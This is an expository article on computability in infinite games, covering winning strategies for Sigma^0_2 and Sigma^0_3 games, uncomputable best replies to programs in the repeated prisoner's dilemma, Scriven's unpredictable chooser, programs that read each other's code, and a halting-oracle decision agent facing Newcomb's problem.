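Suppose two players name numbers forever, and the first player wins if the second names 0 only finitely often. The rules may forbid 0 in some positions and require it in others. No finite part of the play settles who wins. Logicians call this a Sigma^0_2 game because the first player wins if there is a round such that for every later round a simple condition holds, here that the second player does not name 0. The raised 0 means that "there is" and "for every" range over whole numbers.

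Aguilera and Lubarsky present Philip Wolfe's proof that one player always has a winning strategy in such games. Applied to this example, the proof builds the set of the first player's winning positions in stages. The first stage contains the positions from which the first player can prevent the second from ever naming 0 again. Each later stage adds the positions from which the first player can ensure that, if the second player names 0 again, the resulting position is already in the set. The process continues, through infinitely many stages if necessary, until a stage adds nothing.

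From a position in the collection, each new 0 takes the game back to an earlier stage. Each stage has an ordinal number, and ordinals can't keep decreasing forever, so the second player names only finitely many more zeros. From any other position, the second player can name another 0 while keeping the game outside the collection, and can repeat this forever.

An infinite time machine can carry out this construction. Each stage involves only games in which any win for the second player comes after finitely many moves, and the machine can solve such games. It marks each winning position on its tape and never erases a mark, so the marks remain through every limit. When a stage adds no marks, the machine has found every winning position and can play for either side.

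### Welch's theorem on Sigma^0_3 games

One more quantifier makes the problem too hard for these machines. In a Sigma^0_3 game, the first player wins if there is a number *n* such that for every *m* there is a *k* for which a program can confirm some condition on the play. For example, the first player might win if some number *n* comes up infinitely often, meaning that after every round *m* there is a later round *k* in which someone names *n*.

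Morton Davis proved in 1964 that one of the players always has a winning strategy in such a game. The logician Philip Welch asked how hard these strategies are to compute. In *Gδσ-games and generalized computation* (2015), he recalls a result from his 2009 paper *Weak systems of determinacy and arithmetical quasi-inductive definitions*, which implies that basic infinite time machines cannot compute all of them.

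The stronger model he uses is an infinite time machine that can call other machines of the same kind. It can pause, give a second machine a program and an infinite input, and find out whether that machine's output eventually settles, meaning that it stops changing, even if the machine keeps running. The second machine can call a third, and so on. If the calls form an endless chain, each machine waits forever for the next one, and the whole computation fails. Robert Lubarsky, who had earlier studied a similar machine that can find out whether computations halt, called this "freezing".

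Welch (2026), in *Higher Type ITTM-recursion and Determinacy of Infinite Games*, gives the fullest account of how this machine relates to the games. The machine's halting problem is to determine which of its programs eventually settle on an output without freezing. Welch proved that this is exactly as hard as determining which Sigma^0_3 games the first player can win, since an ordinary program can translate any question of either kind into a question of the other kind.

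Part of the proof turns a computation into a game. The second player claims that the computation fails, and must describe, one fact at a time, a countable universe of sets in which it does. If the claim is true, the second player can describe a genuine universe and win. If it is false, the description must contain a flaw, an infinite descending sequence of supposed ordinals. The first player doesn't know where this sequence is, so she keeps infinitely many lists, one for each guess. She wins if, for some list, every round is followed by a later one in which she adds to that list, which is a Sigma^0_3 condition. When the claim is false, at least one guess is right and its list grows forever, so she wins.

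The machine can compute a winning strategy for the first player in every Sigma^0_3 game that the first player can win. It goes through the stages of Gödel's constructible universe until it finds a strategy that passes a test for being a winning one. These stages are numbered by ordinals, and each contains the sets that can be defined from the previous one.

The same search can't always work for the second player, who can win some games only with strategies the machine can't compute. Otherwise, the machine could search for winning strategies for both players at once and would always find one for whoever can win. It could then determine who wins every Sigma^0_3 game, and so solve its own halting problem. The player who had to last forever was at a similar disadvantage in Blass's games.

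Welch also located the missing strategies. Every computation that succeeds does so before a certain countable ordinal, α0, which Welch compares to the event horizon of a black hole. A computation still running at α0 may continue for a long time, but it freezes by a later countable ordinal, β0. The second player's strategies can be defined from everything in the constructible universe before stage β0, and no earlier stage is enough for all the games.

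There are games that none of these machines can win. Suppose the players name numbers forever, a fixed program translates the finished play into an ordering, and the first player wins if it is a well-order. An infinite time machine could determine who won any finished play of such a game. According to Aguilera and Lubarsky, Donald Martin used an axiom beyond the usual ones to find how complex the winning strategies need to be, and Harvey Friedman showed that some of these games have no winning strategy anywhere in the constructible universe. Everything an infinite time machine writes from a blank tape belongs to that universe, as does everything written by a machine that can query others. Neither kind of machine can therefore produce a winning strategy for those games, even for a player who has one.

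## Best replies to a known program

A winning strategy has to work against every opponent, which is often more than a player needs. Suppose the opponent is a deterministic program and the player has a copy of it. The player can run the copy on any history to see what the opponent would do next, and then only needs a best response to this one program.

If the game has a last round, a simple search will find a best reply. The player tries every sequence of its own moves, uses its copy of the opponent's program to fill in the opponent's replies, and keeps the sequence with the highest payoff. But if the game repeats forever, a move made now may change how the opponent plays a million rounds later, and no search can look at all the rounds.

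### Opponents with finitely many states

Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, describe an opponent that works like a combination lock. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The opponent defects until the player has made a certain series of moves, and then cooperates for as long as the player defects. If the series has 20 moves, a player who doesn't know it may still not have found it after a million rounds. A player with a copy of the program can work out the series before the game starts.

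This opponent is a finite automaton, so a program can always find a best reply to it. The player's moves take the automaton from state to state. If only the long-run average payoff matters, the program can list the loops of states that the player can reach, pick the one that gives the player the most per round, and choose moves that enter and repeat it.

Limits on the opponent's memory help in a similar way. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2026) proves that if an opponent remembers only the last *K* rounds, the player has a best response that also remembers only the last *K* rounds. Tit-for-tat, for example, remembers one round, since it cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's previous move.

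An ordinary program can remember the whole history. The trouble arises because it can also run longer simulations as the number of rounds grows.

### Scoring a game that never ends

Whether a reply is best depends on how the players add up infinitely many payoffs. Let *u*1, *u*2, *u*3, … be a player's payoffs in successive rounds.

- **Discounted payoff.** Each round counts *δ* times as much as the one before, where the discount factor *δ* is between 0 and 1. The total is (1 − *δ*)(*u*1 + *δu*2 + *δ*²*u*3 + …). The factor 1 − *δ* normalises it, so that a player who gets 3 points in every round has a payoff of 3.
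- **Limit of means.** The payoff is the limit of the average (*u*1 + … + *u*T)/*T* as *T* grows. If the averages never settle, the definition takes their lower limit, which is roughly the lowest level they keep returning to.

Discounting gives the early rounds the most weight, whereas under the limit of means no finite number of rounds affects the payoff. For example, a player who gets nothing for a billion rounds and 3 points in every later round has a payoff of 3.

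### A program with no best reply

Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the limit of means and constructed two opponent programs. One has no best response, computable or not. The other has a best response, but no program can play it.

*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) describes a simple opponent in the prisoner's dilemma to which the player has no best response. The opponent defects until the player first defects. If that happens in round *t*, the opponent from then on defects in every (*t* + 1)th round and cooperates in all the others.

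A player who keeps defecting after round *t* therefore averages 4 − 3/(*t* + 1) points. Defecting at once gives 2.5, waiting until round 2 gives 3, and waiting until round 299 gives 3.99. Waiting one more round always raises the average, but a player who waits forever cooperates against constant defection and gets nothing. So there is no best reply, although a program can get as close to 4 as its user likes.

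### A quiz about programs

Knoblauch's other result is more surprising because the best reply exists in that case. Dargaj and Simonsen construct opponents of this kind by making the player take a quiz.

Program *n* is a "zero program" if it stops and outputs 0 when run on its own number, *n*, and a "nonzero program" if it stops and outputs anything else. Many programs are neither, because they never stop on their own number. The set of zero programs and the set of nonzero programs are recursively inseparable, which means that they have no members in common and that no decidable set contains all of one and none of the other.

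To see why, suppose that some program *k* always finishes, outputs 1 for every zero program and 0 for every nonzero program. For all other programs, it may output either 0 or 1. Now run *k* on its own number. If it outputs 0, it is a zero program and should have output 1. If it outputs 1, it is a nonzero program and should have output 0.

The argument resembles the one about the halting problem. Sorting is impossible even though *k*'s task was easier than a halting predictor's, since any answer about a program that runs forever would have been acceptable.

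This makes the sets suitable for a quiz that a program can mark. In the halting quiz, nobody could refute a contestant who wrongly said "it stops". Here every wrong answer concerns a program that does stop, so anyone who keeps simulating will eventually find the mistake. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent can run the quiz as follows:

1. Rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are test rounds. The player's move in round 2^*n* counts as an answer about program *n*. Cooperating means "zero" and defecting means "nonzero".
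2. After *T* rounds, the opponent takes each program *n* that it has already asked about and runs it on its own number for *T* − *n* steps.
3. If one of those programs has stopped and the player's answer about it was wrong, the opponent defects. The mistake stays in the history, so the opponent goes on defecting forever.
4. Otherwise the opponent cooperates.

The opponent does a finite amount of work before each move, so its strategy is computable. The player's best reply is to cooperate in test rounds about zero programs and defect in all other rounds. This earns 4 points per round, except in some test rounds, where it earns 3. Only 19 of the first million rounds are test rounds, and their share keeps shrinking, so the average tends to 4, the highest payoff in the game.

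No program can play this reply, or any other that avoids punishment. If one could, a second program could simulate the match up to round 2^*n* and output 1 if the player cooperates in that round and 0 if it defects. This second program would separate the zero programs from the nonzero ones, which no program can do. Every computable reply therefore gives at least one wrong answer that the opponent eventually detects. From then on the player gets at most 1 point per round, so its payoff is at most 1.

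Having a copy of the opponent doesn't solve the player's problem. The player can use it to simulate what would happen after each of the two possible answers. If program *n* stops, one simulation will eventually show the opponent starting to defect, and the player will know to give the other answer. If program *n* never stops, both simulations run forever without a defection, so the player never learns that either answer would be fine.

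A level-1 halting oracle would be enough to play the best reply. The player could use it to find out whether program *n* halts and, if so, run the program and read its output. Faster hardware wouldn't be enough, even against a slow opponent that runs each program for only a few more steps per round, because the player must commit to an answer after a finite amount of computation and the opponent can keep checking it forever.

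### Punishment that keeps returning

One mistake on the quiz permanently ruins the player's result. After that, a program that always defects does as well as any other still could. Fortnow and Whang call such opponents "vengeful" and allow the player a grace period. A reply is eventually optimal if, for some number of rounds *r*, it does at least as well as every strategy that makes the same first *r* moves. Constant defection is therefore an eventually optimal reply to the quiz.

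They then constructed an opponent against which no computable reply is even eventually near-optimal. It plays in phases, and phase *m* lasts 2^*m* rounds. The number *m* encodes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*.

1. Each pair *i* and *j* has its own test round. In phase *m*, the opponent takes the history up to the test round for *i* and *j* and runs program *i* on it.
2. If program *i* finishes in exactly *k* steps and outputs the move that the player actually made in that round, the opponent defects for the whole phase.
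3. Otherwise it cooperates for the whole phase.

Suppose program *i* is playing for the player, and that in the test round for *i* and *j* it took *k* steps to choose its move. When the phase for *i*, *j* and *k* arrives, the opponent repeats the calculation, gets the same move and defects. This happens for every *j*, so the punishments keep recurring. Each phase is about as long as all the earlier ones together, so a phase in which the player gets at most 1 point per round pulls the average down to at most about (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. The averages keep returning to that level or below, so the player's payoff is at most 2.5.

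A player who isn't a program can get 4. In the test round for *i* and *j*, this player cooperates if program *i* would have defected and defects otherwise, including when program *i* never produces a move. The player's move never matches program *i*'s, so the opponent always cooperates. This is diagonalisation again, but here the player must carry it out, by differing from every program in at least one round.

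A grace period doesn't help, because any finite series of opening moves can trigger only finitely many punished phases. After any opening, someone can still get a payoff of 4, while a program can still get at most 2.5. Fortnow and Whang state their theorem for tolerances below 1, but the argument covers any tolerance below 1.5.

This opponent also needs only time polynomial in the round number to choose each move, so an ordinary computer could play its part for a long time. A player with Yitz's laptop would still fall at least 1.5 points short of the best possible average.

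### Which games allow this

None of these opponents would work in rock-paper-scissors. Dargaj and Simonsen found the exact condition under which such opponents work in two-player games with finitely many moves, repeated forever and scored by the limit of means.

For each move by the opponent, there is a highest payoff the player can get in reply. The smallest of these is the player's minmax payoff, the most it can secure when the opponent tries to hold it down. If the player has at least two moves and some outcome gives it more than its minmax payoff, then there is a computable opponent against which the player has a best response but no computable one. There is also a computable opponent against which it has no best response at all. If no outcome gives the player more than its minmax payoff, it has a computable best response to every computable opponent. Checking the condition takes a single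 pass through the payoff table.

| Game | Most the player can get against each opposing move | Minmax payoff | Highest payoff | Best reply to a program always computable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 against cooperation, 1 against defection | 1 | 4 | No |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1 against each of the three moves | 1 | 1 | Yes |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent can reward or punish the player by choosing between a move that lets the player score up to 4 and one that limits the player to 1. It can't do this in rock-paper-scissors, because the player can beat any move. The player runs a copy of the opponent's program to find its next move, plays whatever beats it, and wins every round. (Game theorists usually put the minmax payoff of rock-paper-scissors at 0, because they let the opponent choose at random.) This method only works if the opponent's program can choose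 its move without waiting for the player's program, which may not be true of opponents that are also predicting the player.

Matching Pennies is a similar game, in which the player wins by showing the same side of a coin as the opponent. Fortnow and Whang proved that a program can do well at it without a copy of its opponent, provided that the opponent runs in polynomial time. The program has a list of all polynomial-time strategies. It starts by assuming that the opponent is using the first one, and moves to the next each time it loses a round. The opponent's strategy is on the list, so the program loses only finitely many rounds.

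An opponent gains nothing by setting quizzes, but it need not lose anything either. Dargaj and Simonsen showed how to build the quiz into a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperate outside the quiz rounds and each averages 3 points. If either breaks the pattern, or the player gives a wrong answer, the other punishes by defecting. The quizzes take up a vanishing share of the rounds, so the opponent has no reason to drop them. No program can carry out the player's strategy in this equilibrium.

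This requires a game with an equilibrium that pays the player more than the minmax payoff. In a game called Deadlock, the player's minmax payoff is 2 and no equilibrium pays the player more, though higher payoffs exist. Some programs in Deadlock still have no computable best response, but none of them belongs to an equilibrium.

The punishment in these equilibria doesn't have to be permanent. If the opponent discovers a mistake in round *T*, it can punish until round *T*² and then forgive. By then the player's average payoff is close to the minmax payoff, however well the player did before round *T*. A best response may now contain finitely many mistakes, but still no program can play one. A table of right answers could correct finitely many mistakes, and the corrected program would tell the two sets apart without error, which no program can do.

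### Exact and near-best replies under discounting

A player could store a table of the correct answers about the first million programs. Its first mistake would then come after round 2^1,000,000. The table wouldn't improve the player's payoff under the limit of means, but with discounting the player would have received almost all of its payoff before that mistake.

Delayed punishment can still make the exact best reply uncomputable. In one such game, the player says "zero" or "nonzero" in every round, and the opponent alone decides whether to give the player a point. The opponent gives a point in every round until it discovers a wrong answer, and then gives no more. A player with a perfect record has a payoff of 1. If the opponent gives its last point in round *T*, the payoff is 1 − *δ*^*T*, which is less than 1 however large *T* is. A best response must therefore answer correctly about every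 zero and nonzero program, which no program can do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the moves do affect the payoff. Defecting in a test round immediately earns an extra point, which may be worth more than avoiding a punishment billions of rounds later. The quiz works only if the opponent offsets this gain. In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, Nachbar and Zame (1996) proved that for a large class of discounted games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best response.

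Research on bounded rationality had often modelled players as finite automata. Every automaton has a best response that is also an automaton, but finding it may take an algorithm that no automaton can carry out. A Turing machine can always carry out that algorithm, so Nachbar and Zame asked whether the difficulty would disappear if the players were Turing machines. Instead it gets worse, because the best response may then be one that no Turing machine can play.

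With discounting, however, a program can always find an epsilon-optimal reply to a known program. The rounds after round *n* carry a share *δ*^*n* of the total weight. If the payoffs in a single round differ by at most *R*, these rounds can change the total by at most *δ*^*n* × *R*.

Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9, that payoffs range from 0 to 5, and that the player will accept a loss of 0.01 in normalised payoff. It must search *n* rounds, where 5 × 0.9^*n* is at most 0.01. The smallest such *n* is 59, since the product is about 0.0111 for *n* = 58 and about 0.00998 for *n* = 59. With two moves per round, the player tries all 2^59 series of moves, or about 5.8 × 10^17, against the copy. It plays the best series and can then move arbitrarily, because any punishment the search misses begins after round 59 and lowers the normalised payoff by less than 0.01.

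Playing arbitrarily after round 59 would be a poor policy for a player that still cares about the game by then. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, therefore asks for replies that stay within epsilon of the best after every history the player thinks possible. The player can do this by searching again before each round and playing only the first move of the best series it finds. The small losses from successive searches can add up, but with a discount factor of 0.9 they total at most ten times the bound for one search. Searching 81 rounds ahead each time keeps the total below 0.01. Nachbar notes that truncating the game also works for a player that is unsure which program it faces, as long as a program can list the candidates and their probabilities.

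Being unsure which program the opponent runs may make the exact best reply harder to find, even if each candidate program is simple. Zhu and Lin consider an opponent that picks a strategy at random, before the game starts, from a known set of constant-memory strategies. They show that finding the exact best reply is a special case of planning with hidden information, which is undecidable in general. They suspect the special case may also be uncomputable, but have not proved it.

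Near-best replies can also take a very long time to compute. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) shows that finding the best way to exploit an opponent's learning algorithm is computationally hard even in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Coming within *T*^*α* points of the best total over *T* rounds is also hard, for any *α* between 0 and 1. The obstacle is running time, so the owner of Yitz's laptop would not face it.

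Cutting the game short works because discounted payoffs are continuous, meaning that two plans that agree for long enough have nearly the same payoff. Since the set of plans is also compact, a best response always exists. The limit of means is not continuous in this way. In a one-player example adapted from Nachbar, the player chooses in each round between Left, worth 0, and Right, worth 1. Playing Left for *n* rounds and then Right forever has a payoff of 1, however large *n* is. This plan agrees with "always Left" for the first *n* rounds, but "always Left" has a payoff of 0.

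More patient players also have to search further. With the same payoffs and tolerance, a discount factor of 0.99 requires searching 619 rounds, and a factor of 0.999 requires 6,212. The search is finite for any fixed factor below 1, but no single number of rounds works for all of them. The discounted version of Fortnow and Whang's theorem shows that no single fixed program remains near-optimal against their opponent as the factor approaches 1, even after a grace period.

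## Players who try to predict each other

A player with a copy of the opponent's program can often find a good reply to it. But the opponent may also have a copy of the player's program and be using it to predict what the player will do.

Matching pennies is the simplest game in which predicting the opponent matters. The pursuer wins a round if the two coins match, and the evader wins if they differ, so each wants to predict the other's next move.

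Take any program for the pursuer that always chooses a side, whatever has happened in earlier rounds. The following program for the evader beats it:

1. Run the pursuer's program on the history so far until it chooses a side.
2. Show the other side.

Because the pursuer's program always finishes, this program does too, and it wins every round. The pursuer can beat any given evader in the same way, by running the evader's program and showing the same side. So every program on either side loses every round to some program on the other, and no computable policy does well against every computable opponent. The proof is the same as the one for the halting problem, with the pursuer's program in place of the predictor H and the evader's in place of *q*.

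The evader's method assumes that the pursuer's program bases its choices only on the history, so a copy makes the same choices. It also assumes that the program always makes a choice and that the evader has enough time to run it before showing a coin.

### Tossing a coin

If the pursuer tosses a fair coin in every round, the coins match with probability 1/2 whatever the evader does. A copy of the pursuer's program doesn't help the evader, because it doesn't contain the results of the tosses. A pseudo-random number generator would not protect the pursuer, since the evader could run that too. The pursuer can't guarantee winning more than half the rounds on average, because the evader can also toss a coin. A pursuer who relies on the coin also averages only half the rounds against an evader who always shows heads.

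Random choice protects better when there are more options. The philosopher Michael Scriven pointed out that someone predicting a random choice among *n* options is right with probability 1/*n*. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) gives a Cold War example in which a defender can properly protect only one city, with a 75% chance of stopping an attack there. If the attacker picks at random between two cities, the defender's chance of success is 37.5%. If the attacker picks among five, it falls to 15%.

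### Scriven's unpredictable chooser

Scriven thought that some choosers could do better than a coin. His argument has a predictor, a chooser and three conditions:

- The chooser must take one of at least two options and is able to take any of them.
- The chooser cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option it takes.
- The chooser knows all the information that the predictor uses, and can work out what it implies about the choice before having to choose.

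Suppose the predictor's information implied that the chooser will turn left. The chooser would work this out and turn right, making the prediction false. Any prediction the information implies is therefore false, so if all the information is true, it implies no prediction about which way the chooser will turn.

A chooser who picks at random among *n* options still matches the prediction one time in *n*. If a surprise is worth *u*, reproducing the prediction and then choosing a different option gains *u*/*n* on average over choosing at random. This gain falls from half the value of the surprise with two options to a hundredth of it with a hundred.

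Although Lewis and Richardson (1966) disagree with Scriven, they deny in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that the predictor could succeed by reaching a prediction and then announcing the opposite. However many times the predictor reverses the prediction, the chooser copies the final version and does the opposite.

Scriven argues that a third person who watches both of them may be no better placed to predict the choice, because the chooser may want to prove that person wrong too and may know what that person knows. A chooser with *n* options can prove *n* − 1 predictors wrong at once, because they must leave at least one option unpredicted. With only two options, if two predictors disagree, one of them must be right.

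Scriven concluded that some deterministic systems are unpredictable, even in principle. The chooser could be an ordinary computer programmed to work out what the predictor will say and then do the opposite.

### Enough time for one player but not for both

David Lewis and Jane Richardson found that Scriven's argument assumes, without saying so, that the predictor and the chooser can both have enough time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out the result of the chooser's calculation, and the chooser has to repeat the predictor's, so the time each needs depends on how much calculating the other does. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe the assumption, and they treat Scriven's conclusion as a good reason to reject it.

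Suppose that simulating a calculation always takes at least one step more than the calculation itself. The predictor can then finish simulating the chooser only by taking more steps than the chooser, and vice versa, so they can't both finish. If the predictor has more time, the chooser runs out of time before learning the prediction, and the prediction is right. If the chooser has more time, the predictor has to guess, and a chooser who can work out the guess will defy it.

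For any given predictor there can be a chooser with enough time to defy it, and for any given chooser there can be a predictor with enough time to predict it. Scriven wanted a single chooser that no predictor could predict, which reverses the order of the quantifiers "for every predictor" and "there is a chooser".

Fortnow and Whang's program for matching pennies shows the advantage of more computing time. It eventually beats every opponent that runs in polynomial time, but it can't run in polynomial time itself. If it did, an opponent that computes the program's next move and plays the opposite would also run in polynomial time and would beat it in every round.

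Scriven could try to rescue the argument by giving the chooser unlimited time. The chooser would then wait until it had either copied the prediction or found that the predictor would never reach one. Lewis and Richardson agree that no predictor with a finite limit could predict such a chooser. But if the chooser can be unlimited, so can the predictor, and neither would stop before finishing. If one did finish, the other could repeat its calculation and finish too. Both would then have finished, as the hidden premise claims and Lewis and Richardson deny. So both would calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson do not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

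They add in a note that Scriven gives the chooser a deadline, so the chooser could be unlimited only in speed. Two owners of Yitz's laptop would be in this position if both had to show a coin after a minute. Suppose each types in a program and a speed, and each laptop then receives everything the other player typed. A player who typed a much larger speed can simulate the other laptop's whole minute and respond to the result. Neither player has a best speed to type, because whoever loses would have done better with a larger number.

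Giving both players Zeno machines doesn't settle the contest either, because no Zeno machine can predict every other Zeno machine.

### Programs that read each other

Economists took up the problem in the 1980s, when game theorists disagreed about what rational play meant. Binmore (1987) wrote in *Modeling Rational Players* that at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium had serious arguments in their favor. The second part of the paper (Binmore, 1988) explored what modeling rational players as computing machines would involve.

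Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, sets out a simple version. Each player is a Turing machine that reads the full text of the opponent's program, "written on his forehead" in Binmore's image, and outputs a move. The players have to be programs rather than arbitrary rules. By another diagonal argument, there are always more rules assigning a move to each possible opponent than there are players, so not every such rule can be a player.

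In a single round of matching pennies, the pursuer's program might try to predict the evader's choice and show the same side, while the evader's program tries to predict the pursuer's choice and show the opposite. If each does this by simulating the other, the pursuer's program simulates the evader's, which simulates the pursuer's, and so on, and neither ever chooses. A better method of calculation couldn't make both programs succeed, because the coins can't both match and differ.

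Rubinstein therefore gives each player a default move, which counts if the program never chooses. In matching pennies, the defaults decide who has the advantage. Suppose both are heads. If the evader's program chooses a move, the pursuer's program can work it out and match it. If the evader's program runs forever, so does the pursuer's, and the defaults match. So the pursuer wins against every possible evader. If the defaults are different, the evader has a program that always wins, for the same reason.

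Rubinstein's general result is that if the two defaults form a Nash equilibrium, each player has a program that always plays a best response to the opponent's actual move. Otherwise there may be no such program. In one of Rubinstein's examples, both players' default is *b*, and the first number in each cell is player 1's payoff:

| | Player 2 plays *a* | Player 2 plays *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays *a* | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
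| Player 1 plays *b* | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays *c* | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Player 1's best response is *a* against *a* and *c* against *b*. But player 2 can use a program that works out player 1's move, then plays *b* if that move is *a* and plays *a* if it is *c*. Player 1 then makes the wrong move every time. Failing to choose doesn't help, because player 1's default move is never a best response.

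This opponent harms itself, because *a* gives player 2 a higher payoff than *b* whatever player 1 does. If player 1 could rely on player 2 to maximise its own payoff, player 1 could play *a* without simulating anything. *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning, 1992) proves a general result of this kind. Programs can play rationally if their opponents also use rational algorithms and the games belong to a natural class of solvable games. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible for many other combinations of games and opponents, but no single algorithm is rational for all of them.

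The games need restricting as well as the opponents. In a round of matching pennies between two deterministic programs, one player must lose and would have won by showing the other side. The loser therefore did not play a best response, so requiring both programs to be rational would rule out every pair.

Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, proves that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, even if all the machines considered are optimising ones. Anderlini attributes this to the fact that no machine can always decide whether a player is rational. For example, player 2 in the game above might run some other program first and play *a* only if that program stops. If it never stops, player 2's default move is *b*, which is irrational. Checking whether player 2 is rational then requires solving a case of the halting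 problem. Canning's players don't need this check because the restriction on opponents already guarantees the answer.

Programs can also respond to each other's text without running it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a program that simulates its opponent and cooperates if and only if the opponent cooperates would simulate each other forever. A program can avoid this by cooperating if and only if the opponent's text is identical to its own. If both players use this program, both cooperate, and if either switched to a different program, the other's program would defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in the choice of programs, even though defecting is the better reply to either move by the opponent.

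To carry out this comparison, a program must recognise its own text. It can't contain a complete quotation of itself, because the quotation would have to be as long as the whole program. Instead, it can quote every instruction except the one that holds the quotation, then check that the opponent's program consists of those instructions and one more holding the same quotation. The weakness of this method is that the program defects over any difference, even one that has no effect on how the opponent plays.

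### When running forever counts as a move

In *The IMP game*, Brand and Dowe (2016) study matching pennies repeated forever. After each round, the players learn only who won. A player's payoff is the long-run share of rounds they win, with a rule for cases where that share never settles. Brand and Dowe trace the set-up to Scriven and note that Lewis and Richardson's reply relies on the halting problem without mentioning it.

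In one version, both players must use programs that always make a choice, but each may pick a program at random before the first round. The game then has no equilibrium. Suppose the evader picks from an infinite list of programs. Because the probabilities add up to 1, some finite set of these programs has a combined probability of at least 99%. The pursuer can use a program that contains this set and copies one member at a time, switching to the next whenever it loses a round, as Fortnow and Whang's program does. With probability at least 99%, the pursuer loses only finitely many rounds.

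The evader can do the same to the pursuer. Whatever strategies the two players use, at least one of them expects to win no more than half the rounds and could win nearly all of them by switching strategies.

Tossing a coin in every round avoids this because it spreads the probability evenly over all infinite sequences of heads and tails, and programs can produce only a tiny part of those. A player who makes one random choice before the game and then follows a deterministic program is still predictable.

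In another version, Brand and Dowe allow programs that sometimes run forever. Running forever counts as showing tails, say, for either player. The pursuer then has one program that loses only finitely many rounds to every program the evader could use:

1. Count the rounds lost so far and call the number *d*.
2. Run program number *d* from a list of all programs on the history so far.
3. If it chooses a side, show the same side. If it runs forever, so does the pursuer's program, and both count as tails.

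If the evader is using program number *x*, the pursuer reaches it after at most *x* losses and matches it from then on. The pursuer couldn't use this method in the first version because, although a program can list all programs, none can list exactly those that always make a choice.

The diagonal argument, in which the evader runs the pursuer's program and does the opposite, doesn't rule this out. Doing the opposite now means showing heads whenever the pursuer's program runs forever. But an evader that simulates the pursuer also runs forever in those rounds, which counts as tails, so the coins match. The policy that would beat the pursuer exists, but no program can play it. In the first version, every program has an opposite that is also a program.

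Ordinary computers could not run this version, because someone has to declare a winner even when a program never answers. The declared results therefore contain information that no program could compute, and a pursuer can exploit that information.

For example, suppose that the evader shows heads in round *n* exactly when program *n* never stops. To prepare for seven of these rounds, the pursuer needs to know which of seven programs stop. It can use an earlier round to test whether at least four stop, by running all seven and showing heads once four have stopped. If fewer than four ever stop, the pursuer runs forever and counts as showing tails. If the pursuer knows what the evader showed in that round, it can tell from the result whether at least four programs stop. Two more rounds are enough to find the exact number. The pursuer then runs the seven programs until that many have stopped,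 and knows that the others never will.

In this way, *m* rounds of questions settle 2^*m* − 1 later rounds. As *m* grows, the share of rounds spent on questions shrinks towards zero.

But the pursuer needs to know the evader's coins in the first few question rounds before it can read the answers, and it usually doesn't know which sequence it faces. Brand and Dowe prove that a program with a random source can overcome both problems by guessing repeatedly. Against any fixed sequence of this type, the share of rounds it wins approaches 1 with probability 1.

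No deterministic program can do this. For each program, some sequence always plays the opposite of what the program shows after losing all the earlier rounds, so the program loses every round. That sequence also belongs to the type, because the evader may now show heads when a program runs forever. Randomising can therefore win nearly all the rounds against an opponent who doesn't adapt, though it can guarantee only half against one who does.

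### An agent that defies proofs about itself

Scriven also mentions the case in which an agent predicts its own choice. An agent that could work out in advance what it was going to do might have trouble considering its other options, because ordinary logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. If the agent will not turn left, then "if the agent turns left, it gets nothing" and "if the agent turns left, it gets a million dollars" are both true.

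Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, discuss a paradox of this kind due to Giacomo Bonanno. An agent must choose between $100 and nothing. If we assume that the agent is rational, it does not choose nothing, so "if the agent chooses nothing, it gets at least $1,000" is vacuously true. But then a rational agent would not choose the $100 either, which contradicts the assumption that it must choose one of the two. Dekel and Gul's remedy is to use rationality to test possible outcomes, but to drop the assumption of rationality while the agent considers an irrational choice.

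Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, takes a different approach, which Slepnev developed with Vladimir Nesov. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory.) The agent is a program inside a larger program that represents its universe, and it has access to the source code of both. Its actions are numbered, and it uses a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A search for a proof is a program that stops if it finds one, so a halting oracle can tell the agent whether a proof exists. The agent then follows three steps:

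1. If the system proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff for which the system proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff". If there is no such proof for some action, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

Slepnev tests the agent on Newcomb's problem. One box contains $1,000. Another contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Action 1 is to take only the second box, and action 2 is to take both. In Slepnev's universe, the predictor runs the agent's own program to see what it will do.

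The universe's code is enough to prove that action 1 leads to $1,000,000 and action 2 to $1,000. But the system might also prove a misleading statement, such as that if the agent takes action 1, it gets nothing. An agent that relied on this statement would take both boxes. The statement would then be true because the agent does not take action 1.

The first step prevents this. If the system proved two different payoffs for action 1, it would also prove the consequence that the agent does not take action 1. The agent would then immediately take action 1, so the system would have proved something false. Therefore, if the system proves only true statements, it never proves a second payoff for either action. The agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

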